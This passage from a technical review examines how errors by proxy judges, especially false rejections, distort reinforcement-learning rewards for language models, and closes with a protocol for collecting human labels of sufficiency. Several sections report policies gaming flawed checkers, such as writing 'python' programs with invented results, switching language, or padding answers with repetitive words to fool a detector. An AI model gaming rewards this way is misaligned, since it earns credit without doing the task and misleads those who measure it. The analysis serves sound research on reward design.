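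With w at 0.2 and f at 15 percent, ten good steps lose 0.30 on average and two lose 0.06. Suppose a right answer is worth 1, and the policy reaches it 90 percent of the time with ten good steps and 70 percent of the time with two. The average rewards would be 0.90 and 0.70 with a perfect judge, but they are 0.60 and 0.64 with the flawed one, so the policy gets more reward by gathering less evidence.

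A reward given only if every step passes is harsher still. With independent errors at the same rate, two good steps both pass 72 percent of the time, while ten all pass only 20 percent of the time. Dividing the total penalty by the number of checks would remove the incentive to take fewer steps, but the policy could then dilute the penalty for a bad step by adding easy ones.

On average, a false-negative rate of f works like a fixed penalty of w × f on every good step. *SAAS* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to answer questions by searching a knowledge base, and in a preliminary experiment penalised its search calls whether or not they were useful. The model searched much less, its accuracy fell below that of a model trained without the penalty, and training collapsed around step 250. This penalty was deliberate and involved no judge, so extending the result to false rejections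 is an inference. The size of the penalty would matter too, since w × f is usually much smaller than w.

### When a withheld bonus is the same as a penalty

Under a group baseline, a false rejection has the same effect whether it withholds a bonus or subtracts an equal penalty, provided every rollout gets exactly one check. A bonus of 0.5 for acceptance gives rewards of 0.5 for accepted outputs and 0 for rejected ones. A penalty of 0.5 for rejection gives 0 and −0.5. The group mean is also 0.5 lower with the penalty, so the advantages are identical.

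El Mansouri and colleagues point out that dividing by the standard deviation also cancels any positive rescaling. A small weight on the sufficiency reward therefore protects the policy less than one might expect. Suppose that, under Liu and colleagues' reward for image crops, all eight rollouts answer correctly in the right format and use the same number of image tokens. Only the reader's verdict then varies, and the advantages are those in the table for groups of eight. Cutting the weight of the sufficiency term from 0.5 to 0.05 would barely change them. The weight matters only when something else in the reward varies too. Li and colleagues compute separate advantages, so a false rejection of a description has its full effect regardless of the answers.

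Penalising rejected steps and rewarding accepted ones are no longer equivalent when rollouts in the same group get different numbers of checks. With a weight of w per step, the two rewards differ by w × n, where n is the number of checks in the rollout. Subtracting the group mean doesn't remove this difference because n varies within the group. More checks tend to lower a rollout's reward under the penalty and raise it under the bonus.

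The simplest example is an optional output, such as an image crop. If the policy answers without cropping, there is nothing to check and the sufficiency term is zero. At a weight of 0.5 and a false-negative rate of 15 percent, a policy that always makes sufficient crops averages +0.425 per rollout with a bonus for accepted crops, but −0.075 with a penalty for rejected ones. Under the penalty, the policy can avoid a loss on this term only by not cropping. The bonus has the opposite fault, because it also rewards crops on questions that don't need them.

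The equivalence also depends on using the group's mean as the baseline. Nie and colleagues study an alternative, A = 2r − 1, which gives every accepted rollout +1 and every rejected one −1, regardless of the others. If the judge rejects the only sufficient output in a group of eight, that output gets −1 instead of the 0 it would get under GRPO. Nie and colleagues prove that penalizing a group of failures raises, on average, the chance that a future group contains a success. The proof assumes the verdicts are correct. If the judge is fallible, the penalty raises the chance of an accepted output, which may not be a sufficient one.

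The fixed reference point still helps, because it provides a training signal from groups that give none under GRPO. In Nie and colleagues' experiments with groups of four, it reached 73.8 percent accuracy, compared with 28.4 percent for normalised group advantages. With groups of eight, the difference was smaller, with 85.8 percent against 81.7. Those experiments checked final answers to arithmetic word problems, so they don't show how the balance of benefit and harm would change with a judge that often rejects good outputs.

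### Rewards that look for the earliest sufficient point

Some rewards use the verdict to decide how much work was necessary, so a false rejection can change the penalties for other rollouts. Tang and colleagues' full method penalizes a rollout only for searches beyond the fewest that any correct rollout needed on the same question, and only if its own answer is fully correct. Suppose three correct rollouts used two, four and five searches. The method penalizes them for zero, two and three excess searches. If the answer matcher rejects the two-search rollout, that rollout loses its reward for accuracy and the minimum rises to four. The method then penalizes the other two for zero and one excess searches.

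Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *SuCo*, apply a similar idea to a single stretch of reasoning. They look for its earliest sufficient prefix, the shortest opening portion that is enough for the right answer, and penalise reasoning that continues much beyond it. The proxy judge is the policy itself. It doesn't write an answer from the prefix. The training code instead reads off the probability that the policy gives to each token of the reference answer, given the question, the prefix and the answer's earlier tokens. The sufficiency score is the geometric mean of these probabilities:

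S = (P₁ × P₂ × … × Pₘ)^(1/m)

A prefix passes if S reaches a threshold. The threshold ranges from 0.5 to 0.9 and is higher for questions on which the policy tends to reason longer.

This score measures the policy's confidence in the stored answer, and a person judging whether a prefix is sufficient would need a different standard. A self-contained mathematics question already includes all the information needed to solve it, so if sufficiency meant having enough information, even an empty prefix would qualify. Human labellers would have to judge something narrower, such as whether a competent person could state the answer from the prefix without substantial further work.

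The score can reject a prefix that meets this standard. Suppose the policy puts all its probability on the right answer, with 70 percent on another wording and 30 percent on the stored form. If the stored form is a single token, S is 0.3, which fails at every threshold. If it is three tokens and the last two have probability 1 given the first, S is the cube root of 0.3, or about 0.67, which passes on easier questions. Gupta and Joshi report that other rewards based on the probability of a reference answer also give too little credit to correct paraphrases.

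The sufficiency term, which Wang and colleagues add to the rewards for a correct answer and a proper format, is:

R = −0.5 · [L > t* + 2] − 0.5 · [answer wrong and L < t*]

L is the number of sentences in the reasoning, t* is the position of the earliest passing prefix, and each bracket equals 1 if its condition is true and 0 otherwise. If no prefix passes, t* is set to infinity. The code looks for t* only within the rollout's own reasoning, so L can be smaller than t* only when no prefix passes. That leaves four cases:

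| Prefixes | Final answer | Sufficiency term |
|---|---|---|
| One passes, and the reasoning ends within two sentences | right or wrong | 0 |
| One passes, and the reasoning goes on for longer | right or wrong | −0.5 |
| None passes | right | 0 |
| None passes | wrong | −0.5 |

Suppose a rollout reaches the right answer after twelve sentences of reasoning, but the first six were enough. If the judge recognises this, t* is 6, the reasoning is four sentences over the allowance, and the penalty term is −0.5. If the judge wrongly rejects the prefixes of six to nine sentences and accepts the prefix of ten, t* is 10 and there is no penalty. If it rejects every prefix, t* is infinite and there is no penalty, however long the reasoning is.

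A false rejection here leaves unnecessary reasoning unpenalized. In a group of eight right answers, where four stop at the sixth sentence and four stop at the twelfth, a correct judge gives the short rollouts +1 and the long ones −1. If the judge places the sufficient point too late in one long rollout, that rollout gets the same +0.77 as the short ones. If this happens in all four long rollouts, every reward is equal and the policy has no incentive to stop early.

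In this design, false positives are the errors that penalize useful reasoning. If the policy assigns high probability to the stored answer after one sentence, perhaps by luck, t* is 1. A rollout that needed six sentences then loses 0.5 for the reasoning that made its answer reliable.

A false rejection can still cause a direct penalty when the final answer is wrong. Suppose the policy stops reasoning as soon as it has reasoned sufficiently, then makes a mistake while writing the answer. The term should be 0, but if the judge has rejected every prefix, it is −0.5, and the update penalizes the rollout as if it had reasoned too little. If the same rollout had continued reasoning for six more sentences, the term would be −0.5 with or without the false rejections.

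Isolated mistakes do little harm. If the judge rejected each sufficient prefix independently 15 percent of the time, t* would move by more than two sentences only after three false rejections in a row, which happens in about 0.3 percent of cases. A split between two ways of writing the answer is more serious because it can lower the score of every prefix. Wang and colleagues show an example in which the score drops quickly after its peak, as the model keeps checking its work. If the peak is 0.68 and the threshold is 0.70, a later prefix may never pass.

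False rejections could also raise the threshold, making further rejections more likely. When they let long reasoning on a question go unpenalized, the policy's average reasoning length on that question may grow relative to other questions. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of length raises the threshold from 0.6 to 0.8. This feedback loop follows from the formulas, not from measurements.

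Wang and colleagues handle the problem differently in an earlier stage, when they shorten existing reasoning to make fine-tuning examples. If no prefix passes, they use the one with the highest score. Using that rule during reinforcement learning would still discourage long reasoning somewhat when the judge rejects every prefix, but it could also penalise reasoning that continued because no earlier point was truly sufficient.

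Removing the sufficiency term raised the average response length from 1,483 to 2,053 tokens but lowered accuracy only from 53.1 to 52.7 percent. The term therefore mainly shortens responses, and false rejections would weaken this effect.

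## What training experiments show about false negatives

Researchers study how false negatives affect training by taking a task with a nearly perfect checker, adding errors on purpose, and comparing the trained policies. They have done this for final answers to arithmetic, mathematics and programming problems. The nearest equivalent for intermediate outputs compares rewards for image descriptions, but those rewards differ in more than their false-negative rates.

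### Injected errors in arithmetic

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira and colleagues trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can check the answers exactly, so the researchers could track the true success rate while the model trained on a corrupted reward. Each run used DAPO, an algorithm closely related to GRPO, and lasted 500 steps, with four attempts at each of 64 new sums per step.

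Some of the added errors were random. The checker rejected 20 or 50 percent of right answers, or accepted the same share of wrong ones. Others were systematic. One checker rejected right answers if the response contained the LaTeX marker for a displayed formula, and another rejected them if it didn't. Other checkers accepted near misses, or any response containing a particular word. The table gives the percentage of first attempts that were right on 500 new sums after training.

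| Error added to the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Rejects 20% of right answers at random | 85.3 | 89.2 |
| Rejects 50% of right answers at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects right answers with the formula marker | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Rejects right answers without the formula marker | 85.1 | 84.6 |
| Accepts 20% of wrong answers at random | 84.0 | 89.7 |
| Accepts 50% of wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
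| Accepts answers within 10% of the right number | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Before training, Qwen got 20.6 percent right and OLMo 16.2 percent. Egashira and colleagues conclude that false negatives, whether random or systematic, mostly delay learning, while systematic false positives make it stall at a lower level or collapse. The pattern held across three random seeds and two other training algorithms.

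Systematic false negatives do little harm here because the policy can learn to avoid them. Once it stops writing in the form the checker rejects, its correct answers earn rewards. This happened even with a checker that rejected every answer in English, although nearly all answers were in English at the start. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to insert repetitive English words that made the language detector misclassify its answers. Both then improved at arithmetic, though later than with the other false negatives.

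To escape in this way, the policy must sometimes produce an answer that the checker accepts. Suppose one response in a hundred is both right and not in English, and these responses are spread evenly over the questions. About 4 percent of groups of four then contain an accepted answer, so two or three of the 64 groups in each step provide a training signal. If the checker rejects every answer in a subject area, no group in that area provides a signal. Egashira and colleagues note this exception and say that training on such an area can at best plateau. They didn't test this claim, but it follows from the GRPO formula.

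False positives do more damage when the policy can learn to trigger them, because it can then earn the reward without giving the right answer. When the checker accepted near misses, it was accepting almost every wrong answer by about step 50, so rewards within a group rarely differed and learning stalled.

Whether training stalls or collapses depends on what else comes with the trigger. Egashira and colleagues measure this with the conditional advantage, the average true advantage of the outputs that contain a trigger t:

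C(t) = average of A* over outputs containing t

Rewarding responses that open with "Certainly" lets the policy keep much of its skill, because these responses usually go on to work through the sum properly. Rewarding responses that mention "python" teaches the policy to make up answers, because these tend to contain a short program followed by an invented result, such as −33.054 for a sum that comes to 79.637. When the checker accepted the "python" responses only half the time, the policy didn't learn to exploit the word, and training went almost as well as with a perfect checker.

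Real judges make both kinds of error, and their combined effect can be hard to predict. Egashira and colleagues combined two errors, rejecting responses in English and accepting those containing "Certainly", and rejected any response that met both conditions. OLMo collapsed completely, while Qwen was only delayed because it switched to Chinese and had little reason to write "Certainly".

"Delay" may also be too mild a word for some of OLMo's results. It finished 13.5 points below the clean run when half its right answers were rejected at random, and 8.9 points below when answers that lacked the formula marker were rejected. These policies might have caught up with more training, but the experiment stopped at 500 steps.

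### Code generation at different values of J

Rad and colleagues' theory says that the sign of Youden's J decides whether a policy improves. They tested it by training Qwen2.5-3B to write Python programs, using 10,239 training problems, groups of eight attempts, and no KL penalty. They treated unit test results as the true verdicts and flipped some of them at random. They ran each setting five times, for 1,410 steps per run. Before this training, the model solved about 12.8 percent of the 594 validation problems on the first attempt.

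| J | False-negative rate | False-positive rate | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 10% | 20% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 50% | 60% | 0.16% |

The policy improved when J was positive, barely changed when it was zero, and lost nearly all its ability when it was slightly negative. These results support the theory's prediction about the direction of learning. The evidence is much weaker for "rate, not fate", the claim that errors change the speed of learning but not where it ends. When 70 percent of correct programs were rejected, the policy gained 40 percent as much as it did in the clean run. Rad and colleagues say they are agnostic about where the runs would have ended.

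At the same J, false negatives did less harm than false positives. Rad and colleagues connect this to their formulas for the last stage of training, but those formulas suggest the opposite, since they predict that errors disappear faster when there are no false negatives. The formulas also apply only once nearly every output is right, and this policy was still wrong more than 80 percent of the time.

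A better explanation is that the harm from each type of error depends on how often the policy is right. By the formula for uniform error, if a policy is right 15 percent of the time, rejecting 70 percent of its right answers leaves the GRPO update with 52 percent of the strength it would have without errors, while accepting 70 percent of its wrong answers leaves 25 percent. False positives do more harm here because most of the policy's answers are wrong. If a policy is right 90 percent of the time and the error rate is 50 percent, false negatives do more harm, leaving 30 percent of the strength, compared with 69 percent under false positives.

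That would also explain why OLMo, which became very good at its sums, lost more from random false negatives than from random false positives. It doesn't explain why Qwen, which also became good at them, did slightly better with false negatives. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) also reports slightly better results with false negatives than with false positives. A 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 48.4 percent on six benchmarks after clean training, 47.8 percent with a tenth of right answers rejected, and 46.8 percent with a tenth of wrong answers accepted. Gupta and Joshi conclude that false positives do more harm than false negatives at equal J. Given OLMo's results, this is too general a rule for random errors.

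### Delay or lasting harm

Some other studies report larger losses. Gupta and Joshi cite Xu and colleagues, who found that the false negatives of an ordinary rule-based checker slowed early learning and left final accuracy at 51.8 percent, against 54.5 percent when they repaired the errors. Cai and colleagues found that training with 20 percent false negatives and 10 percent false positives did worse than training that corrected for them. El Mansouri and colleagues reported that random flips caused losses of 0.2 to 30.7 points.

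Part of the disagreement is about when to stop training. A policy that learns more slowly will be behind at any fixed number of steps, which some researchers may report as a delay and others as a lower final accuracy. Gupta and Joshi's table of outcomes lists OLMo's run with 50 percent false negatives as a lower endpoint, while Egashira and colleagues classify random noise as causing delay.

Rad and colleagues' equation gives a rough estimate of how long OLMo would need to catch up. If every sum were equally hard, a policy that started at 16 percent accuracy and had half its right answers rejected would need about 2.3 times as many steps to reach 93.5 percent, or roughly 1,200 instead of 500. A run of that length would be a fair test of the delay account. Egashira and colleagues also trained a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model for only 250 steps. The gap between clean and delayed runs was larger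 than for the smaller models, which they attribute to the shorter training.

More training steps don't help if the training method lowers the level at which performance settles, as a KL penalty does in theory. El Mansouri and colleagues used such a penalty and a fixed number of passes through the data. They also left out ratio clipping, a standard limit on how far one update can change the policy. According to Gupta and Joshi, a short test with clipping restored raised accuracy under noise by about 6 points. Some of the largest reported losses may therefore come from the training method as well as from the judge's errors.

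Task difficulty could matter too, but these experiments don't isolate it. Rad and colleagues' programming problems were harder for their policy than the sums were for OLMo, but the models, algorithms and error rates also differed. The formulas for uniform error suggest that random false negatives weaken training most on easy questions. Testing this would require varying the difficulty while holding the model and the false-negative rate fixed.

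Model size explains little. When the checker rejected half of a model's right answers, the smaller of Egashira and colleagues' two main models lost 1.5 points and the larger lost 13.5. Model family seems to matter more. In a study by Lv and colleagues that Gupta and Joshi summarise, Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.0 percent on a mathematics benchmark when the rewards for 40 percent of questions were flipped, compared with 75.9 percent without noise. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30 percent were flipped, although J was still 0.4.

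Qwen models may need to learn less from the reward because they already have much of the skill. Lowering the sampling temperature from 1 to 0.6 raised the untrained Qwen3-1.7B from 20.6 to 53.3 percent on Egashira and colleagues' sums, while OLMo rose only from 16.2 to 28.3 percent. Gupta and Joshi describe another case, in which random rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 points on a mathematics benchmark and correct rewards improved it by 29.1. Researchers still disagree about why. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, so the literature may understate the harm of false negatives for other models.

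The type of error explains more than any of these. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) changed how errors were distributed while keeping the rate at 10 percent. Their policies wrote short Python programs and were rewarded by the share of unit tests passed. Qwen3-8B ended at 0.884 without noise, 0.883 when they flipped the results for a whole group at once, and 0.863 when they flipped the results for individual attempts. GLM4-9B showed a larger difference, 0.895 against 0.835, but most of these comparisons rest on one or two runs.

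Flipping every reward in a group reverses every advantage in it. If this happens with probability p, the expected advantage is (1 − 2p) times the true one. At p = 0.1, that is 80 percent of the true advantage, and it still points in the right direction. A judge that makes only false negatives can remove a group's training signal but can't reverse it. This suggests that false negatives affecting a whole group should do less harm than flips, provided they don't hit the same questions every time.

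Real checkers often repeat the same errors on the same task. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) points out that noise experiments usually redraw their random flips on every attempt, so the errors average out over training, whereas a real test suite's errors don't change between attempts. That study is about wrong programs that pass, but a wrong stored answer or a judge that can't do the required reasoning will produce false negatives that are just as persistent. Plesner and colleagues also redrew their noise on every encounter and say that their experiments don't model persistent blind spots.

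The studies that find only a delay and those that find lasting harm therefore often examine different errors. A policy can average over random rejections and learn to avoid a rejected form, although either may take longer than the training budget allows. It can't learn from a question on which the judge rejects every answer, however long it trains. This distinction still doesn't explain some results. Egashira and colleagues' two formula-marker rules are mirror images, and OLMo could satisfy either by changing its format, yet it finished 8.4 points lower under one than under the other.

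Experiments with model judges don't isolate the effect of false negatives, because such judges differ in several ways at once. Plesner and colleagues replaced the unit tests with a model that predicted their results. Peak reward was 0.900 with the real tests, 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter judge. These were single runs, and the comparison doesn't show how much of the loss came from false negatives. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), which studies judges that grade responses against a list of criteria, also doesn't establish which errors cause which training outcomes.

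### Rewards for image descriptions

Wu and colleagues provide the closest evidence on intermediate outputs. In their graph-colouring task, the policy first lists the edges it sees in a picture and then colours the nodes. They trained Qwen3-VL-2B for 100 steps with a reward that gave equal weight to the description and the final answer:

R = 0.5 · description reward + 0.5 · final-answer reward

The experiments used three description rewards. The ground-truth reward compared the policy's list with the real one. The teacher reward compared it with a list that a stronger model, Gemini 3 Flash, had written from the picture. For the reader reward, the policy tried once per description to colour the graph from its own description, without the picture.

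| Reward for the description | Correlation with exact correctness | Final answer right | Description exactly right | Final answer right when given the true list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (final answer only) | 0.35 | 18.8% | 22.6% | 31.0% |
| Reader, one attempt | 0.32 | 18.4% | 21.8% | 27.6% |
| Teacher | 0.96 | 21.0% | 25.0% | 30.6% |
| Ground truth | 1.00 | 22.4% | 25.4% | 30.0% |

The first row shows the correlations for the final-answer reward. The reader's reward was no better a guide to the description than the final-answer reward, and adding it improved neither the descriptions nor the final answers. The teacher's reward gave most of the benefit of using the ground truth.

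False negatives are a likely reason for the reader's failure. Wu and colleagues don't report its error rates, but the policy is poor at colouring graphs even when it has the true list. If 23 percent of descriptions were exactly right, a reader that failed on 69 percent of those and succeeded on 6 percent of the others would produce a correlation of about 0.33. Its success would depend mainly on whether the policy can solve the puzzle, which the final-answer reward already measures.

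The differences are small for single runs on 500 test items. The 4-point gap in final answers between the reader and the ground truth is about 1.6 standard errors if the two sets of answers are treated as independent samples. When Wu and colleagues repeated one Sudoku run five times, the final accuracies had a standard deviation of 2 points. The three rewards also differ in their false positives, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of false negatives.

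Even a perfect description reward does not always help. Adding the ground-truth reward at the best weight found raised final accuracy by 2.0 to 6.0 points in three combinations of model and task, but lowered it by 1.6 points for InternVL3.5-2B on Sudoku. Putting more weight on descriptions tended to improve them but worsen reasoning. So a sufficiency reward's failure to raise accuracy is not by itself evidence of a bad judge.

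Averaging the reader's verdict over four attempts makes it a much better guide to the description, but Wu and colleagues didn't train with the averaged verdict. Their experiment therefore shows that a poor reader can be useless as a reward, but it doesn't show whether a less noisy one would have helped.

They also trained on real images, using a direct rater, Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, to judge the descriptions. Accuracy was higher than with training on final answers alone on MathVerse (28.7 versus 27.4 percent) and MMMU-Pro (25.1 versus 24.2 percent), and the same on HallusionBench (63.6 percent). The rater's false-negative rate is unknown because they report no comparison with human verdicts.

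### What carries over to sufficiency rewards

The results for random errors should carry over fairly well, for the same reason as the formulas for uniform error. So should the results for questions on which the judge rejects everything. On those questions, the sufficiency reward gives no useful signal for the description, though a separate reward for the final answer can still improve the policy.

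In the arithmetic experiments, changing the language or format left the sum just as easy to check. It's less clear that avoiding a judge's false negatives would be harmless when a policy writes descriptions. The policy might make them longer, repeat the question, or drop a table that a person would find clearer. OLMo's repetitive English shows that a policy can adopt a pointless habit while its measured accuracy rises. If the sufficiency reward is meant to give people evidence they can inspect, such a habit does harm, but no experiment has measured that harm.

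The danger of false positives that a policy can trigger probably carries over, since Xing and colleagues saw caption writers exploit flawed judges in much the same way. This limits how lenient a judge should be, because a change that removes many false negatives could still make training worse if it adds an error that the policy can learn to trigger.

The idea that false rejections teach a policy to gather less evidence is still a conjecture. The experiments with injected errors don't test this, because the policy gets one verdict on each finished response and can't avoid the judge by taking fewer steps. The penalties for repeated checks and optional crops follow from the reward formula, but nobody has measured how strongly a policy responds to them.

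Wu and colleagues' graph-colouring task could be used to test the effect of false negatives directly. Because the true edge list is known, an experimenter could compare a clean run, which rewards every exact description, with runs that reject 20 or 50 percent of them, either at random or according to their format. Any difference from the clean run would come from the false negatives alone. Letting the policy choose whether to zoom in on parts of the picture would also show whether it starts to avoid the judge.

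## Collecting human judgements of sufficiency

In the graph-colouring task, a program can compare a description with the true list of edges. Most captions, crops and retrieved passages have no such list, so people have to judge whether they were sufficient. Their verdicts become the reference labels, and a mistake in a label looks the same as a mistake by the proxy judge. Lenient raters make the judge look worse than it is, because some of its correct rejections count as false negatives. Strict raters hide real false negatives by rejecting sufficient outputs that the judge also rejected.

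### Writing the criterion

The team should settle the sufficiency criterion before labelling starts. Raters need more than the requirement that there be enough correct information to answer without the source. They also need to know how much background knowledge they may use, how much work they should be willing to do, and how to treat errors that don't affect the answer.

Small choices of wording can change the verdict. *Anytime-Valid Answer Sufficiency Certificates for LLM Generation via Sequential Information Lift* (2025) is about when a model can stop writing, and it has GPT-4o call a response sufficient if it "contains the complete answer and requires no further tokens". Under that rule, a perfect list of a graph's edges would fail because it doesn't contain a colouring.

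A short pilot helps to find gaps in the rules. For *eTracer* (2026), which links sentences in an answer to the evidence for or against them, annotators received written guidelines with boundary cases and worked examples, and practised on ten samples with feedback. Two annotators then agreed on the evidence with a kappa of 0.87. Kappa is agreement corrected for chance, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance level. The result doesn't show that the pilot helped, but practising on ten samples takes very little work.

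Annotators should judge sufficiency with a plain yes or no. Qiu, Han and Huang (2026), in *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency*, had two annotators label 250 scientific claims, each paired with evidence selected to be related but insufficient. The options were insufficient, supported, contradicted, ambiguous and invalid. The annotators chose the same option 94.4 percent of the time (kappa 0.73). But when both chose "insufficient", they agreed on the kind of insufficiency, such as a near miss or partial evidence, only 54.9 percent of the time.

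*A Guide for Manual Annotation of Scientific Imagery* (2025) recommends offering in-between labels so that annotators can choose with more confidence. If the reward is yes-or-no, though, someone still has to decide whether "partly sufficient" counts as sufficient. Asking annotators for a yes-or-no label and a separate confidence rating keeps the same information.

### Two questions to put to raters

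One option is to ask raters, "Is this enough to answer?" This measures what they believe about the output. It is quick, and raters can say no even when a guess would probably be right. But people may think they could answer until they try, and a false caption can look adequate.

Hindsight can also bias answers to this question. A rater who knows that Bob was born in New York may think that his mother's birth there is enough to show it, although it isn't. Seeing the source can have the same effect, because a vague caption is easier to interpret after looking at the picture. Joren and colleagues labelled their 115 question-and-context pairs without using reference answers or model responses, which removes the most obvious cause of hindsight.

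The alternative is to tell the rater to answer from the output alone, which measures whether that person can reach the right answer. A careless or unskilled rater, like an automated reader, may fail to do so even when the output is sufficient.

Raters can also answer correctly without the evidence. Joren and colleagues sorted the cases in which models answered correctly from insufficient context, and most of their categories would apply to people too. For example, someone guessing on a yes-or-no question has a 50 percent chance of being right. In another case, the question is which role an actress in a certain film played on *Married... with Children*, and the context lists the film's actresses but not their roles on the show. A fan of the show could answer from memory.

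Liu and colleagues tell their model reader not to use "any external knowledge or assumptions". Human raters can't forget what they know, and a complete ban would be too strict anyway, since interpreting even Ali's train journey requires some geography. A workable rule allows general knowledge but excludes facts about the particular people or things in the question. Giving some raters only the question shows how often people can answer it without the evidence.

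Hindsight and outside knowledge both make labels too lenient, which inflates the judge's measured false-negative rate. Labels are too strict when annotators fail to work out an answer. Researchers can limit all of these errors by asking annotators for an answer first, then a verdict, and only then showing them the source.

### An instruction sheet

Annotators judge sufficiency in two parts, first without the source and then with it. In the first part, they see a question and some material, such as a description, image crops or passages. They write down the answer that the material supports, or "can't tell" if it leaves several answers open, and they shouldn't guess. They may use general knowledge, such as geography, arithmetic and the meanings of words, but nothing else they know about the particular people, places or things in the question. They may also use pen and paper, since material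 can be enough even if finding the answer takes work. They then choose "enough", "not enough" or "faulty question", rate their confidence and mark the part of the material they relied on, ticking "answer only" if that part only states an answer. In the second part, they answer the question again from the source, leaving their first answer as it is. If the answers differ, or they relied on something false, they note what was wrong or missing and choose a final verdict, ignoring length, style and any errors that don't affect the answer.

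The team compares these answers with the stored answer only after the rater has finished. If the rater's answer from the source differs from the stored answer, the team reviews the item.

For reasoning prefixes, step 3 should instead ask whether a competent person could state the answer without substantial further work.

The sheet should come with examples that the team has already decided, such as these:

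| Question | Material | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Which dates on the whiteboard are still free? | A caption that lists every date but omits that two are crossed out | Not enough |
| What is the smallest number of colours this graph needs? | A correct list of the graph's edges | Enough |
| What sport does Mia play? | Two passages, one about a Mia from New York who plays basketball and one about a Mia from California who plays volleyball | Faulty question |

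The whiteboard item adapts a case from *Read Before You Use* (2026), which tested what happens when captions replace the images in a model's stored memories. Of 245 memories that had been sufficient for their questions, 60.8 percent were still sufficient with captions by GPT-4o mini and 67.3 percent with captions by Qwen3-VL-4B. In the whiteboard case, the captions did not mention that some dates were crossed out. A rater would probably accept such a caption in part 1, since only a comparison with the source would show that something is missing.

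The graph item is there because a tired rater may reject it for the same reason a weak reader does. The Mia item departs from Joren and colleagues, who count its context as sufficient because it answers the question for either Mia. That makes sense for analysing retrieval, but a reward with one stored answer can't credit both answers.

### Drawing the sample

The sample should come from the training run's logs, with each output exactly as the judge received it. It has to include both accepted and rejected outputs, because rejections alone would give the false omission rate but not the false-negative rate.

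The sample also needs outputs from early in training, to capture errors that the policy later learns to avoid, and from late in training, to capture any new forms it has adopted. It should include both easy and hard questions, because a judge's error rate can differ greatly between them. The share of rollouts with a correct final answer is a convenient measure of difficulty.

Crossing these divisions gives eight cells, and sampling 50 outputs from each gives 400. The cells won't be equally common in training, so the team must record how many outputs each cell contained and how many the team sampled from it. If one cell had 20,000 outputs and another had 2,000, each labelled output represents 400 in the first and 40 in the second. Estimates for the whole run must weight each labelled output by the number it represents.

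A sample in which almost all outputs are sufficient also gives little evidence of how reliable the raters are. In *From Articles to Premises* (2026), two annotators judged whether statements extracted from fact-checking articles made sense on their own. For one extraction method, they agreed on 87 percent of statements, but Krippendorff's alpha, another measure corrected for chance, was only 0.255. Both had given most statements the top rating, so they would often have agreed by chance.

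Insufficient examples created by a rule, such as keeping only passages that the dataset doesn't mark as evidence, also need human labels. Qiu and colleagues' annotators found that 27 of the 250 pairs selected as insufficient in fact supported or refuted the claim.

Outputs for the same question tend to share errors, so labelling one output for each of many questions is more informative than labelling many outputs for a few questions. If the team later uses some labels to adjust the judge and others to test it, all outputs for a question should go in the same set.

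### Hiding what would bias raters

Raters shouldn't see the judge's verdict, the stored answer, the policy's final answer, the model's name or the training step. Hiding the verdict matters most, because a rater who sees it may go along with it. *SAFE-MR* (2026), a study of rumour detection, used GPT-5.6-Sol to produce the first labels for whether evidence was sufficient, and people then reviewed them. This saves time, but labels made this way would be a poor test of GPT-5.6-Sol as a judge.

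*ViStep-RL* (Chen, Qin and colleagues, 2026) describes a blind protocol close to what a sufficiency reward needs. The researchers trained a vision-language model to work through a series of images. Each image disappears when the next arrives, so the model has to save what it needs in written records and retrieve them later. A program checks the evidence during training, and the researchers used human ratings to compare the trained policies.

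The study covered 600 traces, which are logs of complete attempts, from three versions of a 7-billion-parameter model on the same 200 tasks. Chen and colleagues trained one version on worked examples, another with ordinary GRPO on final answers, and the third with their own method. Three annotators independently rated every trace without knowing which version had produced it, and they saw the three traces for each task in random order.

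Annotators saw the task, the source images, the tool outputs, and the log of records saved and retrieved, but not the final answer. They answered three yes-or-no questions and rated from 1 to 5 how much the trace would help a reader check the answer. A trace met a yes-or-no criterion if at least two annotators judged that it did.

| Criterion | What the annotator checked | Fleiss' kappa | Unanimous |
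|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence validity | Every stored record matches its source image | 0.744 | 88.2% |
| Provenance validity | Every record names its image and the tool event that produced it | 0.716 | 79.7% |
| Downstream support | The retrieved records suffice to determine the answer | 0.674 | 75.7% |

Fleiss' kappa extends the chance-corrected measure to more than two raters. Agreement was lowest on downstream support, the sufficiency question, probably because the other two criteria mostly require comparing a record with something on the screen, while judging sufficiency requires thinking through what could follow from the record. The majority judged the records sufficient in 55 percent of traces from Chen and colleagues' method, 51 percent from ordinary GRPO and 45 percent from the model trained on worked examples.

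Hiding the final answer doesn't fully prevent hindsight here, because annotators could work out the answer from the source images. They needed those images to check the first criterion, but they could have judged sufficiency before seeing them. Each annotator also saw every task three times and may have remembered the answer. Reusing tasks makes the comparison between policies fair, but reference labels are safer if each rater sees only one output per question.

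Blinded raters still bring their own habits to the task. The guide to image annotation warns that annotators tend to reuse labels they have used recently, favour interpretations that fit their first impression, and keep that impression despite contrary evidence. Mixing accepted and rejected outputs in random order helps reduce the reuse of recent labels.

A detailed checklist can bias raters. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) compared raters who checked responses for specific errors with raters who gave only an overall score. Those who had checked for errors gave overall scores that were more closely related to those errors. A sufficiency checklist that mentions vague wording might therefore lead raters to reject vague outputs that still settle the question. This is a reason to ask raters for their verdict before their reasons.

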